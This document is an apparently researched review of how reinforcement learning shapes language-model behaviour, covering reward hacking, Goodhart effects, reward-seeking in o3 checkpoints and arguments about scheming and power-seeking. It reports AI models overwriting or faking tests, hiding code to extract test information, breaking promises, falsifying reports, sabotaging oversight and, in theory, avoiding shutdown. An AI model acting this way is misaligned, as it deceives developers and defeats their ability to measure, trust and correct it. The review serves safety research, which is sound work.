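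Shang and colleagues also found the effect in a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. They added two requirements to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb, and trained the model with GRPO under two reward schemes. One gave 0.5 for each requirement the answer met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. If one requirement was much easier for the model at the start, the model could end up learning only that one with partial credit but both with all-or-nothing rewards. If the two requirements started out similarly easy, both schemes tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit taught both requirements quickly and all-or-nothing rewards failed, so whether the model gets stuck depends on more than the initial probabilities.

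### Which reward errors matter

The harm done by a mistake in the reward depends on the starting policy, because the training path does. Shang and colleagues divide mistakes in a proxy reward into harmful, benign and beneficial ones by their effect on the true reward during training. Rewarding a mediocre output too little is beneficial when it keeps the policy from stalling on that output. Rewarding a bad output too highly is harmful if that output ends up with the highest reward, because training can then lead to reward hacking. It can also be harmful when another output has a higher reward, since the policy may stall on the bad one.

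Benign mistakes come in two kinds. If an output's mistaken reward is still below the initial average, the output generally doesn't gain probability, so the exact size of the mistake makes little difference unless the output was the best one. A mistake on an output that the model almost never gives is also benign, because the output's probability is a factor in its slope. Shang and colleagues prove that for any fixed length of training, policies trained with and without such a mistake stay close if the affected outputs are rare enough at the start.

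The hack in the toy example is a mistake of this last kind. Its reward of 1 is entirely undeserved, yet after 10,000 updates the policy is nearly the same as it would have been without the mistake. After 300,000 updates it does nothing but hack. The mistake is therefore benign only for a run of a certain length, and the starting probability that the proof allows shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. The bound is also very cautious. To keep the two policies within 1% of each other, it covers a hack with a starting probability of 0.1% for only about a third of one update of size 1, although the policies in the example stay close for hundreds of thousands of updates.

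This matters in practice because developers need to choose between reward models before training. The usual test is ranking accuracy, the share of cases in which the reward model scores the preferred answer above the others. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against 13 reward models each, using another reward model as a stand-in for the truth. They compared ordinary ranking accuracy with a version that ignores mistakes on answers scored below the language model's current average. The modified version was usually better at predicting which reward model would lead to the largest true improvement, which supports the theory. But the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative, so most of what makes a reward model work well with a given language model remains unexplained.

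### Rewards that help and then harm

Optimizing a proxy reward can also improve performance on the true objective for a while and then reduce it. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. The achievable combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Any reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy's value under that reward rises steadily as the policy moves in that direction. Training on a proxy starts somewhere inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, the true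 reward will rise at first. When the policy reaches a face, it can't go further that way, so it turns and moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

We can see this with three actions: failing, honest work and hacking. Suppose the true reward is 1 for honest work and 0 for the other two, while the proxy reward is still 0 for failing, 0.8 for honest work and 1 for hacking. The policy starts by choosing each action a third of the time, and we change the probabilities directly instead of through softmax scores.

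1. The steepest way to raise the proxy takes 0.6 from failing for every 0.2 it gives to honest work and 0.4 it gives to hacking. This continues until the policy never fails, does honest work 44% of the time and hacks 56% of the time. The true reward has risen from 0.33 to 0.44.
2. The only way left to raise the proxy is to swap honest work for hacking. The true reward falls to 0.

The true reward rises throughout the first stretch, and no one can find the boundary from measurements taken there, however precise they are.

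To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly chosen rewards. For each true reward, they made a series of proxies by blending it with a second random reward in different proportions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, which produced 30,400 data points. This pattern was less likely the closer the proxy was to the true reward. The 19.3% depends on the environments and proxies they generated, so we can't infer from it how often the same thing happens with language models.

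Karwowski and colleagues also don't measure progress by counting updates. For instance, they varied the strength of a term that keeps the policy random and found the best policy at each strength, so every point on their curves is an optimum of a slightly different objective. The fall in true reward therefore occurs across a series of endpoints, and it applies to a single training run only to the extent that the run passes through similar policies. They expect most algorithms to follow roughly the same path, because most algorithms resemble the steepest climb. But a policy's path can be very different. In the softmax example, the policy goes from its starting point almost all the way to honest work before it turns.

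Developers can also use the geometry to decide when to stop. Each time the policy turns at a boundary, it gains less proxy reward per unit of distance moved. If developers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, they can stop as soon as this gain drops below sin θ times what it would be with no boundaries in the way. In the example, the angle is about 71 degrees and the threshold is 0.71. The gain is 0.75 on the first stretch and 0.14 on the second, so developers would stop at the turn, just before the true reward begins to fall.

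In the experiments, the rule prevented every such fall, but it gave up on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the kind of environment. In the example, it stops at a true reward of 0.44, while a policy that always did honest work would get 1. The rule has to guard against every true reward consistent with the angle, so it often stops when continuing would have helped. It also gives no protection if the real angle is larger than the developers thought.

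The best-known measurement of this pattern in language models is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. As Karwowski and colleagues describe it, Gao and his co-authors trained language models against reward models that had learned from a "gold standard" reward. As this training went on, the gold-standard score rose and then fell. The pattern was less pronounced with larger reward models and more training data. Here, too, an early improvement in the gold-standard score was a poor guide to the score after much more optimization.

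*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) shows a similar divergence in agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer's terminal, and shows that it depends on the starting model. Reinforcement learning from one starting model raised scores on tasks like those in training but lowered scores on other benchmarks. When the researchers changed only the starting model, using one that had first learned from a more diverse set of examples, reinforcement learning raised scores on the other benchmarks, both with all-or-nothing rewards and with partial credit.

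Two of the starting models, one fine-tuned on narrow data and one on diverse data, scored about equally well before reinforcement learning but ended up far apart. The researchers suggest that a model that already has the skills for its training tasks has less need for shortcuts. They describe the drop on other benchmarks as consistent with reward hacking, which is weaker than observing the hacks, because a model that had specialised too much in its training tasks could show the same drop without exploiting any flaw in the reward.

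## What experiments on language models show

No one can work out a language model's training exactly, so researchers have to train models and examine the results. Some have checked how far the reward reached in a run falls short of the maximum. Others have compared models that behave alike in training, or tested one model at several points in a run.

### How close training gets to the optimum

A policy gradient update learns from differences in reward. If nearly all of a model's answers to a question earn the same reward, the update has almost nothing to work with, even if a much better answer exists. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for a single question the size of the average gradient is at most

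6 × L × γ × s^(2/3)

Here L is the number of tokens in the answer, γ measures how sensitive the network's token scores can be to changes in its parameters, and s is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own answers. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. The best achievable reward doesn't appear in the bound.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. If the model is right once in a thousand attempts, s is about 0.03 and the last factor is 0.1. If it is right once in a million, the factor is 0.01. The actual gradient can be much smaller than the bound. If each answer had its own softmax score, the slope for the correct answer at that second success rate would be only about one in a million. A model that is right 999 times in a thousand has the same s as one that is wrong 999 times in a thousand, so a tiny gradient can mean that training has nearly succeeded or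 that it has barely started.

Rescaling the updates doesn't help much. Adam rescales the update for a whole batch, so questions with varied rewards still dominate it, and PPO's gradient shrinks in the same way as the ordinary policy gradient. Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem because developers supply the better answer.

Razin and colleagues looked for the problem in GRUE, a set of seven language datasets for reinforcement learning. In three of them, pretrained models had many inputs on which the reward barely varied and was well below the best. Reinforcement learning did little to improve the models on these inputs, and it did worse relative to supervised fine-tuning on datasets with more of them. Raising the learning rate, adjusting the softmax temperature and adding a bonus for randomness were not enough to fix this. A short phase of supervised fine-tuning beforehand worked better.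 On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the inputs let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it got after fine-tuning on all of them.

So for some inputs, training did not approach the optimum in practice, but a small change to the starting point brought it much closer. These experiments predate today's reasoning models, so they are weak evidence about how often the problem arises in current training runs.

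Later work has concentrated on right-or-wrong rewards, which developers use to train models on mathematics and code. Suk and Duan also explain how updates that point the right way can stop helping. They track the log-odds of success, log(J / (1 − J)). Each update changes the log-odds by the step size times the update's alignment with the gradient gap, with an error of at most a constant times the step size squared. If the constant is 1 and the step size is 0.05, the error can be as large as 0.0025. An alignment of 0.1 then gives an expected gain of 0.005, so the log-odds must rise. An alignment of 0.04 gives an expected gain of only 0.002, which the error could cancel.

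With a fixed learning rate, the success rate can level off below 100%, and if the learning rate is too high, performance collapses. Suk and Duan report that their theory closely matches simulations and GRPO training of the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A flat reward curve is therefore poor evidence that a run has reached the optimum, though the theory doesn't show which flat curves would rise again with a lower learning rate.

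*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares three rewards for training a model to explain its decisions by citing the features behind them. Each run lasted 150 updates and started from a fine-tuned model that scored 0.731 on an exact measure of explanation quality. Using that measure as the reward raised the score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. When only the final outcome was rewarded, 137 of the 150 updates contained no learning signal, and the score ended at 0.714, a change within the noise. The third reward checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision, and the model learned to exploit it by padding its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three would do.

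Reward hacks are a good test of whether training finds the optimum, because researchers often know of a hack that earns full reward and can check whether the model learned it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduces a coding environment in which Qwen3-4B can overwrite the tests that score it. In closely related experiments, *Steering RL Training* reports that the model found the hack in every observed run, within about 80 to 100 updates. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about charts but is rewarded only for the format of its answers. Its reward became 4.7 times as high, while its accuracy became only 1.1 times as high. These results support the claim that training reaches a shortcut that is easy to find, but they involve rewards with an obvious flaw.

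In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (June 2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained two larger models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, on a varied set of coding environments with exploitable flaws, without telling the models about the flaws. Both models learned to hack, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first. But in an environment called SWE-Fixer, where a change to the test settings skips all the tests, Kimi never found the hack, so it finished training without a behaviour that would have been rewarded. Yudelson and Ivanov note that Kimi was less inclined to hack at the start and that they had trouble finding good training settings for it.

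Yudelson and Ivanov had also designed another environment so that no single trick would work on every task. Both models still found one, which was to replace basic programs such as bash, which runs the test commands, with a dummy that always reports success. This hack did not become the dominant one, though they think it might have in a longer run. When training stopped, the policies were still mixtures of hacks that worked on some of the tasks. We would expect this pattern if a better solution were slowly becoming more common, but only a longer run could confirm it.

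EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also reports differences between models. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of exploits, then gave them tasks without asking them to look for exploits. GPT-OSS models used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen models in under 5%. EleutherAI speculates that this difference is related to its finding that Qwen was slow to learn to hack in reinforcement learning. If so, how soon a run finds a hack depends on the model as well as the reward.

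### Same reward, different models

In experiments that accompany their proof about equally rewarded policies, Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately produced a model that earns about as much reward as another but behaves very differently in other situations. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on 1,500 answers to multiple-choice questions, each labeled A or B. Each answer came from either Alice, who answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, or Bob, who does the opposite. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time.

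Then they ran reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. Across five random seeds, the model learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on the same questions rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect.

The original Gemma model, which had not been trained on these characters, got 65% of the questions right. Under label A, it would earn about as much reward as the trained model, so a developer who looked only at the reward would rate the two about equally. Under label B, the trained model refuses every question, while the original would not be expected to.

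Further training doesn't necessarily remove a difference like this. Barzdukas and colleagues built another model whose behaviour depended on the year in the prompt. Training on questions from 2025 improved its answers to those questions, but it still performed poorly on 2026 and 2027. Another round of training on 2026 questions fixed its performance on 2026 but didn't change its performance on 2027. The effect of training on one label also appeared in Qwen, Llama and a larger Gemma model, and in a version where one character reasoned in English and the other in Chinese.

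These experiments show that the starting model can determine how the trained model behaves in situations the reward never covers. They don't test the prediction that training favors the more common of two equally rewarded patterns, because Alice gets more reward than Bob under label A. The researchers created the two characters deliberately, so the results don't show how often developers create something similar by accident.

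According to *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, the 2025 experiment *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* found that training a model on correct outcomes can still make it hack more if the reasoning in the training examples contains thoughts about exploits. This fits how training works, since each update reinforces the reasoning along with the final answer. A grader that checks only the final answer gives two sets of examples with the same answers equal scores, even if the reasoning in one set is full of plans to cheat. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so it is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

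Anthropic researchers changed the reason for a behaviour during reinforcement learning itself. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), they gave a model documents that described reward hacks, then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had used for real models. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary, the model learned to hack and also became misaligned in unrelated ways, such as committing sabotage and cooperating with malicious people. Its average score on six tests of misalignment began to rise at about the time it started hacking in more than 2% of episodes. The score did not rise in a run that used the same environments but penalised hacking.

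That comparison changes the reward, so it doesn't show that equal rewards can produce different models. Inoculation prompting comes closer, because developers leave the reward alone and add an instruction to the training prompts that presents hacking as acceptable. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* reports that this changed how the Anthropic model behaved elsewhere even though its behaviour in training stayed the same. The policy gradient formula allows for this because each token becomes more likely only after the text before it, including the prompt. Training with the instruction can strengthen hacking that the prompt permits, while training without it can strengthen hacking against the developers' wishes.

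This supports the view that reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns, but it doesn't prove that the prompt works by changing the model's motives. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* concedes that no existing result cleanly separates that explanation from the alternatives, even though the paper's argument depends on motives mattering. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that inoculation prompting is a partial remedy and can still lead to undesirable behaviour in other situations.

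Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's main result in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained openly available models on programming-contest problems with three possible hacks. The models learned to hack consistently, but only some runs produced broader misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov put the average misalignment score in the best cases at about 4% to 12%, with large differences between random seeds.

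In some of these runs, the researchers added a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalised model still learned to hack, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. The model trained without the penalty reasoned openly about the hack and showed more misalignment.

In their own experiment, Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no broader misalignment in either model. Scores on Anthropic's six tests stayed near zero, except on one that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. They also tried to provoke misalignment by reversing inoculation prompting: partway through training, they told the model that it must never hack because hacking would be evil. The model's reward dropped briefly while it obeyed, then recovered as it went back to hacking. After about 50 updates with this prompt, they found slightly more hacking on one test and no other change.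 The model had already learned to hack before they added the prompt, so this doesn't show what would happen if the prompt had been there from the start.

| Study | Models | How they learned about the hacks | Misalignment beyond hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025) | Claude | From documents or the prompt | Consistent across tests |
| Golechha, Black and Bloom | Olmo-3 and GPT-OSS | From documents or the prompt | Some, inconsistent |
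| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B | By trying things during training | Almost none |

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a reward-hacking version of OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more likely than a comparison model to sabotage oversight. This model doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table. A test for one kind of misalignment can miss another, so the table's "almost none" applies only to the tests that Yudelson and Ivanov ran.

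Yudelson and Ivanov note that Anthropic also produced misalignment without documents about hacking, by describing the hacks in the prompt, so the documents alone may not explain the results in the table. They doubt that their own models are resistant, because both became misaligned after supervised fine-tuning. Another possibility is that a model comes to treat itself as a cheater when it has only a few hacks to learn, but just learns the tricks when it needs many different ones. The studies differ in models, environments and algorithms, so comparing them can't show which of these matters. One commenter also said that several private attempts to produce misalignment through reinforcement learning had failed and that nobody published them, which would make the effect look more common than it is.

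Yudelson and Ivanov also argue that their models had not learned a general drive for reward. In an unfamiliar maze task, the models could have searched the computer's files for the scoring rule. The few times they did, they exploited the rule successfully, but mostly they tried one idea and stopped. This is evidence that these particular runs did not produce a coherent reward-seeker. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that more training might have produced one, and that a small penalty for long answers may have discouraged searching.

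### Reasoning about reward over a training run

Most of the evidence on whether models think more about reward as training continues comes from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. OpenAI saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, examined some of these checkpoints in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). Højmark and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that study, say it found many examples of models reasoning explicitly about how to pass coding tests and get a high score. Some checkpoints frequently searched for the script that graded them and read it.

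*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tested o3 checkpoints on prompts that contained an instruction and a field hinting that an answer that violated the instruction would get the reward. Late checkpoints followed the hint more often than early ones, even when the researchers encoded it in an obscure, extremely hard-to-read programming language. But the late checkpoints ignored the hint when the field had a name like "cost" or "loss", which suggests that they weren't just following any conspicuous hint.

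Warnings reduced the behaviour without eliminating it. The late checkpoint sometimes treated the warning as a bluff when told that a person would review the reasoning behind any answer that broke the instructions. The finished version of o3 followed the hints less often than the late checkpoint. In the discussion, one of the researchers agreed that safety training had probably undone or at least masked the tendency, and said the biggest open question was how much it had undone and how much it had only masked. The growth during reinforcement learning and the lower rate in the released model are both real findings, and one can't be inferred from the other.

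Written reasoning is an unreliable measure, however, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it. Asking directly has another problem, since a capable model may recognise the question as a test. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 treats a conflict between a user's preference and a grader's as a trap and sides with the user. They therefore define reward-seeking as the extent to which changing a model's beliefs about what a grader rewards changes what the model does.

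To change those beliefs, they fine-tune a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. In one version, the documents describe a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. They train a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences swapped. They then give both copies coding tasks that mention neither preference, and compare how often each copy uses comprehensions. If each copy favors the style its documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader rather than the users.

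The two preferences have to conflict for the test to show whom a model is trying to please. In an earlier version, the documents described only one party's preference, and the results left this unclear. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must agree with the law, and used comprehensions.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of GPT-OSS that they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right target in most cases, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They attribute this more to the model than to the method, partly because GPT-OSS already favoured graders before they modified it.

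They then applied the test to four checkpoints of o3, from early to late in its reinforcement learning. For each checkpoint they trained 36 copies, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: graders, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the late checkpoint sided with the grader more than the early one did in every pairing that included the grader. This increase was large on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two. The pairings without the grader changed little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

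The test with the most direct bearing on safety had the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then face a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which the copies broke it:

| Checkpoint | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
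| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference grows from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds, which account for the fact that a rate near 0% or 100% can't move much further. The late checkpoint is also more honest than the early one when it believes that the grader rewards honesty, so a developer who tested it only under that belief would conclude that training had improved its honesty. The gap widened in a second task too, in which the model could falsify reports.

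This is good evidence for the marginal claim that, averaged over that stretch of the run, the updates made o3's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later checkpoints being better at absorbing the documents, and concluded that none accounted for the results. But they studied one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The checkpoints also share a starting point, so the results can't show whether a model that began with less interest in graders would have caught up. *Physics of RL* predicts that varied training should increase this dependence, but a rise in one run doesn't test its claim that adding environments strengthens the effect.

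The test also doesn't show whether a model that plainly pursues reward wants it for its own sake or is a schemer, since both motives are rewarded equally. One of the researchers behind the toy environment wrote of the late checkpoint that "we can't tell what it is". A commenter thought a schemer would avoid such an obvious hack, because getting caught might lead developers to retrain it. The researcher replied that a model could reasonably expect developers not to pay for expensive retraining over something so minor.

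Højmark and colleagues also tested two reward hackers that another group, Redwood Research, had trained from GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5. On short Python tasks, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original GPT-OSS and 86 in the hacker trained from it. For Kimi, the figures were 2 and 15. Højmark and colleagues infer that the hackers had acquired a broad tendency to satisfy graders, since the documents never mentioned the hacks the models had learned. Yudelson and Ivanov trained hackers from the same two models and inferred that theirs had learned a collection of tricks with only a weak drive behind it.

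The two conclusions are less opposed than they look. Højmark and colleagues measured which of two easy options a model prefers once it believes a grader cares, while Yudelson and Ivanov tested whether a model would work to find out what an unfamiliar grader rewards. A model can have a strong preference about coding style and still make little effort to search a computer for the grader's scoring rule. Both papers report that GPT-OSS changed more than Kimi.

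Newer evidence comes from Anthropic's reports on its models, which Højmark and colleagues summarise. When Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8, it found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 internally represented easy-to-hack environments differently from hard-to-hack ones, and this difference grew over training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its training reward fell. This last result is the most informative for predicting further updates, because it suggests that the representation was helping the model earn reward. The result doesn't show whether training would keep strengthening the representation once the model had learned other ways to do well.

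There is less evidence about finished models, and it usually concerns how they behave rather than whether a tendency is growing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. In METR's standard setup, the model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had evaluated. It had hidden code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the tests it had to pass. This shows that a model can still target its evaluation after training ends. Without earlier checkpoints, we can't tell whether the tendency was rising or falling when training stopped, or how much of it safety training had already removed.

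### An experiment that would separate the positions

None of these studies combines different starting points with training that continues well past the usual stopping point. Højmark and colleagues followed one run, Barzdukas and colleagues used short runs on small models, and Yudelson and Ivanov stopped while at least one powerful hack was still uncommon. A decisive experiment would start from several versions of the same model that differ in how inclined they are to reason about reward, train them all under one fixed reward, and measure them repeatedly, at the usual stopping point and long after it.

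The toy calculation from earlier shows why the length matters. Suppose that choosing answers by predicted reward earns 0.01 more on average, that the step size is 0.1, and that developers would normally stop after 10,000 updates. This is how often each version would choose that way:

| Starting probability | After 10,000 updates | After 100,000 | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 99% | 99.9% |
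| 10% | 31% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 16% | 99.9% |

The three models are almost indistinguishable after a million updates. At the usual stopping point, though, they look entirely different, which might lead someone to conclude that the starting point decides the outcome. If the advantage were exactly zero, they would stay at 50%, 10% and 1%, or move further apart if the more common of two equally rewarded patterns became even more common. A short experiment can't show whether the advantage is zero, because a 1% tendency barely changes over 10,000 updates either way.

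If the runs converged, that would support Christiano's argument that a small, steady advantage eventually wins. If they stayed apart even though the reward-seeking answers kept earning more, something would have to be preventing the updates from acting on the difference. This could be because, as Turner suggests, a model protects its early values by avoiding experiences that would change them. If the runs stayed apart because the answers earned the same, that would support Mallen and Shlegeris's prediction that the starting point determines which motive a model ends up with when several earn equal reward.

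The experimenters would therefore have to measure the reward advantage during each run instead of assuming it. They would also need a second trait that can't affect reward, for comparison. For example, Geodesic suggests fine-tuning a model on answers that solve coding tasks but sometimes call bugs goblins, varying how often they do so, and measuring how often the model still does it after reinforcement learning. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much the result depends on which answers the model happened to sample first.

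A flat result could also mean that the model never tried the rewarded behaviour. To rule this out, an experiment should include at least one starting version that already shows the behaviour regularly. If that version keeps the behaviour and earns more reward while the others never find it, the others stopped short of the optimum because they explored too little, as Kimi seems to have done on SWE-Fixer.

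Long runs bring practical problems. Late in Yudelson and Ivanov's training of GPT-OSS, the model began to produce random tokens in a small share of its answers, and they discarded that part of the run. They had also changed the mix of environments during training, which helps a model discover hacks but means that the objective did not stay the same. A fixed mix would make the results easier to interpret but would probably slow discovery.

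The measurements would also require a lot of fine-tuning. Five starting versions with three random seeds each, measured at four points, would give 60 checkpoints. Højmark and colleagues used a full set of 36 fine-tuned copies for each o3 checkpoint, and doing the same here would require 2,160 copies. Restricting the test to a single coding feature and the conflict between graders and users would reduce that to 120, but the test would then rely on one feature to represent reward-seeking in general.

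## How arguments about AI risk move from one claim to the other

Until someone runs an experiment like that, forecasts of what advanced AI systems will want must rest mostly on argument. Six of the best-known arguments contain a step from what scores best to what training produces, or from what some updates do to what the finished model is like. Such a step can be sound if the writer supplies the premise it depends on, and some of these writers do.

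### Playing the training game

Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, follows an imaginary model called Alex. A company trains Alex by reinforcement learning on human ratings and other scores, over a huge variety of tasks, until the model can do scientific research on its own. Cotra assumes that the company races to build the most powerful model it can and takes only obvious precautions. On those assumptions, she thinks an AI takeover is more likely than not.

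Cotra's main premise is an endpoint claim. Human raters make predictable mistakes, so Alex gets more reward for repeating their mistaken beliefs than for correcting them. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have got more reward for hiding that the Earth goes round the sun. Cotra calls it "playing the training game" when a model knowingly ignores what its developers intended wherever that gets more reward. Better raters or more varied tasks would change which behaviour scores best. But she argues that an honest policy isn't optimal as long as Alex can see a few situations where dishonesty gets more reward, and that without such situations it only ties with playing the training game.

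Up to this point, she has compared how much reward different policies earn. She then says Alex will act on what it knows about its raters "because Alex's training pushes it to maximize its expected reward", which is a claim about what updates do. Updates that raise reward don't always move a model toward the policy that earns the most. In the earlier example with honest work and hacking, they moved it away from that policy for 74,000 updates.

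The strength of the push depends on how often dishonesty raises the reward. Suppose it does so in one episode out of 10,000 and adds 0.5 there, so that its average advantage is 0.00005. In the toy calculation used earlier, with a step size of 0.1, a model that starts out playing the training game 1% of the time needs about 22 million updates to reach one half. If dishonesty adds the same amount in one episode out of 50, the model needs about 110,000. The optimum is the same in both cases. Cotra has reason to expect something closer to the second case, because flattery and a show of hard work can earn a higher rating in almost any conversation with a rater.

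She also supplies a premise to bridge the gap, that gradient descent "may well be suboptimal in many strange ways" but probably not in the ways most convenient for us. Anyone who expects training to produce an honest model even though honesty earns less reward therefore needs to explain why. She says she would change her mind if researchers repeatedly and correctly predicted particular failures of gradient descent. For instance, they might predict that a model rewarded for approaching red objects would go to purple ones instead.

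This is a fair demand when the advantage is common and the model already exploits it some of the time. It is less fair when the opportunities are rare, because it is then unsurprising for a policy gradient to miss them, as Kimi K2.5's training missed the hack in SWE-Fixer.

Some of Cotra's supporting arguments are marginal claims from the start. She argues that if Alex ever tries to edit its own records, the update will strengthen whatever inclination led it to try, and a later penalty may not undo that. She also argues that even if Alex doesn't care about reward and ends up with a mix of other motives, most of them would be easier to satisfy without humans in control, so she expects it to seek control anyway. This argument depends on whether the motives are ambitious enough to be worth a takeover and whether any of them would hold the model back, rather than on the step from endpoint to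 update.

### Theorems about optimal policies

In 2021, before his essay on reward, Turner published *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* with Logan Smith and other colleagues. They proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown.

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among ten others. If we draw a reward for each of the eleven outcomes at random from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Shutting down is therefore optimal for one reward function in eleven, and staying on is optimal for the rest, about 91%.

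This is an endpoint claim about a large collection of objectives, and the title includes the word "optimal". It becomes a different kind of claim when a reader drops that word and takes the theorem as a forecast about trained systems. To make that forecast, we would need to know that training gets close to an optimal policy and that the reward functions developers choose are like random draws. Turner's doubts in *Reward is not the optimization target*, about exploration and reading reward as the agent's goal, apply to this use of the theorem too. He no longer regards the theorem as good evidence about trained systems.

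Two later papers try to fill the gap. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replace the requirement that the agent be optimal with a requirement that its decisions be easy to redirect. In the small case, if we swap the rewards of shutdown and some other outcome, the agent should change its destination to match. A network with one fixed habit would fail this condition, however it acquired the habit.

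Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár address training directly in *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023). They assume that an agent has learned one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. If that goal is drawn at random, the agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. In the small case, if training never reached any of the eleven outcomes, every way of valuing them fits the training rewards, so a random draw favours staying on ten times out of eleven, as before.

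Krakovna and Kramár therefore supply the missing premise, that the goal is chosen at random, and openly call it a simplifying assumption. Their conclusion depends heavily on it. But a language model trained on millions of stories about obedient and disobedient machines, and then on examples of good conduct, doesn't get its goal at random. Its goal could be more or less dangerous than a random one, and the theorem doesn't show which.

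### The nearest goal that earns full reward

In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, part of his report on scheming, Carlsmith considers a model that has just come to understand its training well enough to game it. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on batches of data.) He supposes that the model's goal at that point probably earns less than full reward, but that the model already knows everything a schemer needs to know. A huge variety of long-term goals would make scheming worthwhile, so one of them is probably close to the model's current goal. Giving the model that goal would then be the easiest way to get it to full reward, so training would turn it into a schemer.

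Carlsmith says that by "easiest" and "nearest" he means roughly "the direction of the steepest gradient in the reward landscape". This definition turns an argument about where the optima are into an argument about the next update. The two kinds of argument sometimes agree. In the earlier example, where the model scores best on the line 2a + b = 5, following the gradient from (0, 0) leads to the closest point on the line.

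Training may not end at the nearest high-reward model, because each update follows the slope of reward at the model's current position. Suppose a model earns a reward of 0.6. If its goal covered a longer period, it would start to scheme and earn 1, but reward stays at 0.6 until the goal has moved nine tenths of the distance. Correcting the model's slightly wrong idea of honesty would also raise its reward to 1. That change is three times as far, but the updates make it because reward rises steadily all the way.

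Carlsmith raises this problem himself when he discusses an example from Hubinger, in which a model that cares about gold coins in the current episode comes to care about gold coins for all time. Hubinger describes this as one simple change, since it only removes a time limit. Carlsmith replies that gradient descent can't simply delete the limit. Each small extension of the model's horizon would have to earn a little more reward, and it isn't clear that it would. The change is even harder if the model also has to build new machinery for reasoning from a distant goal back to reward in the current episode.

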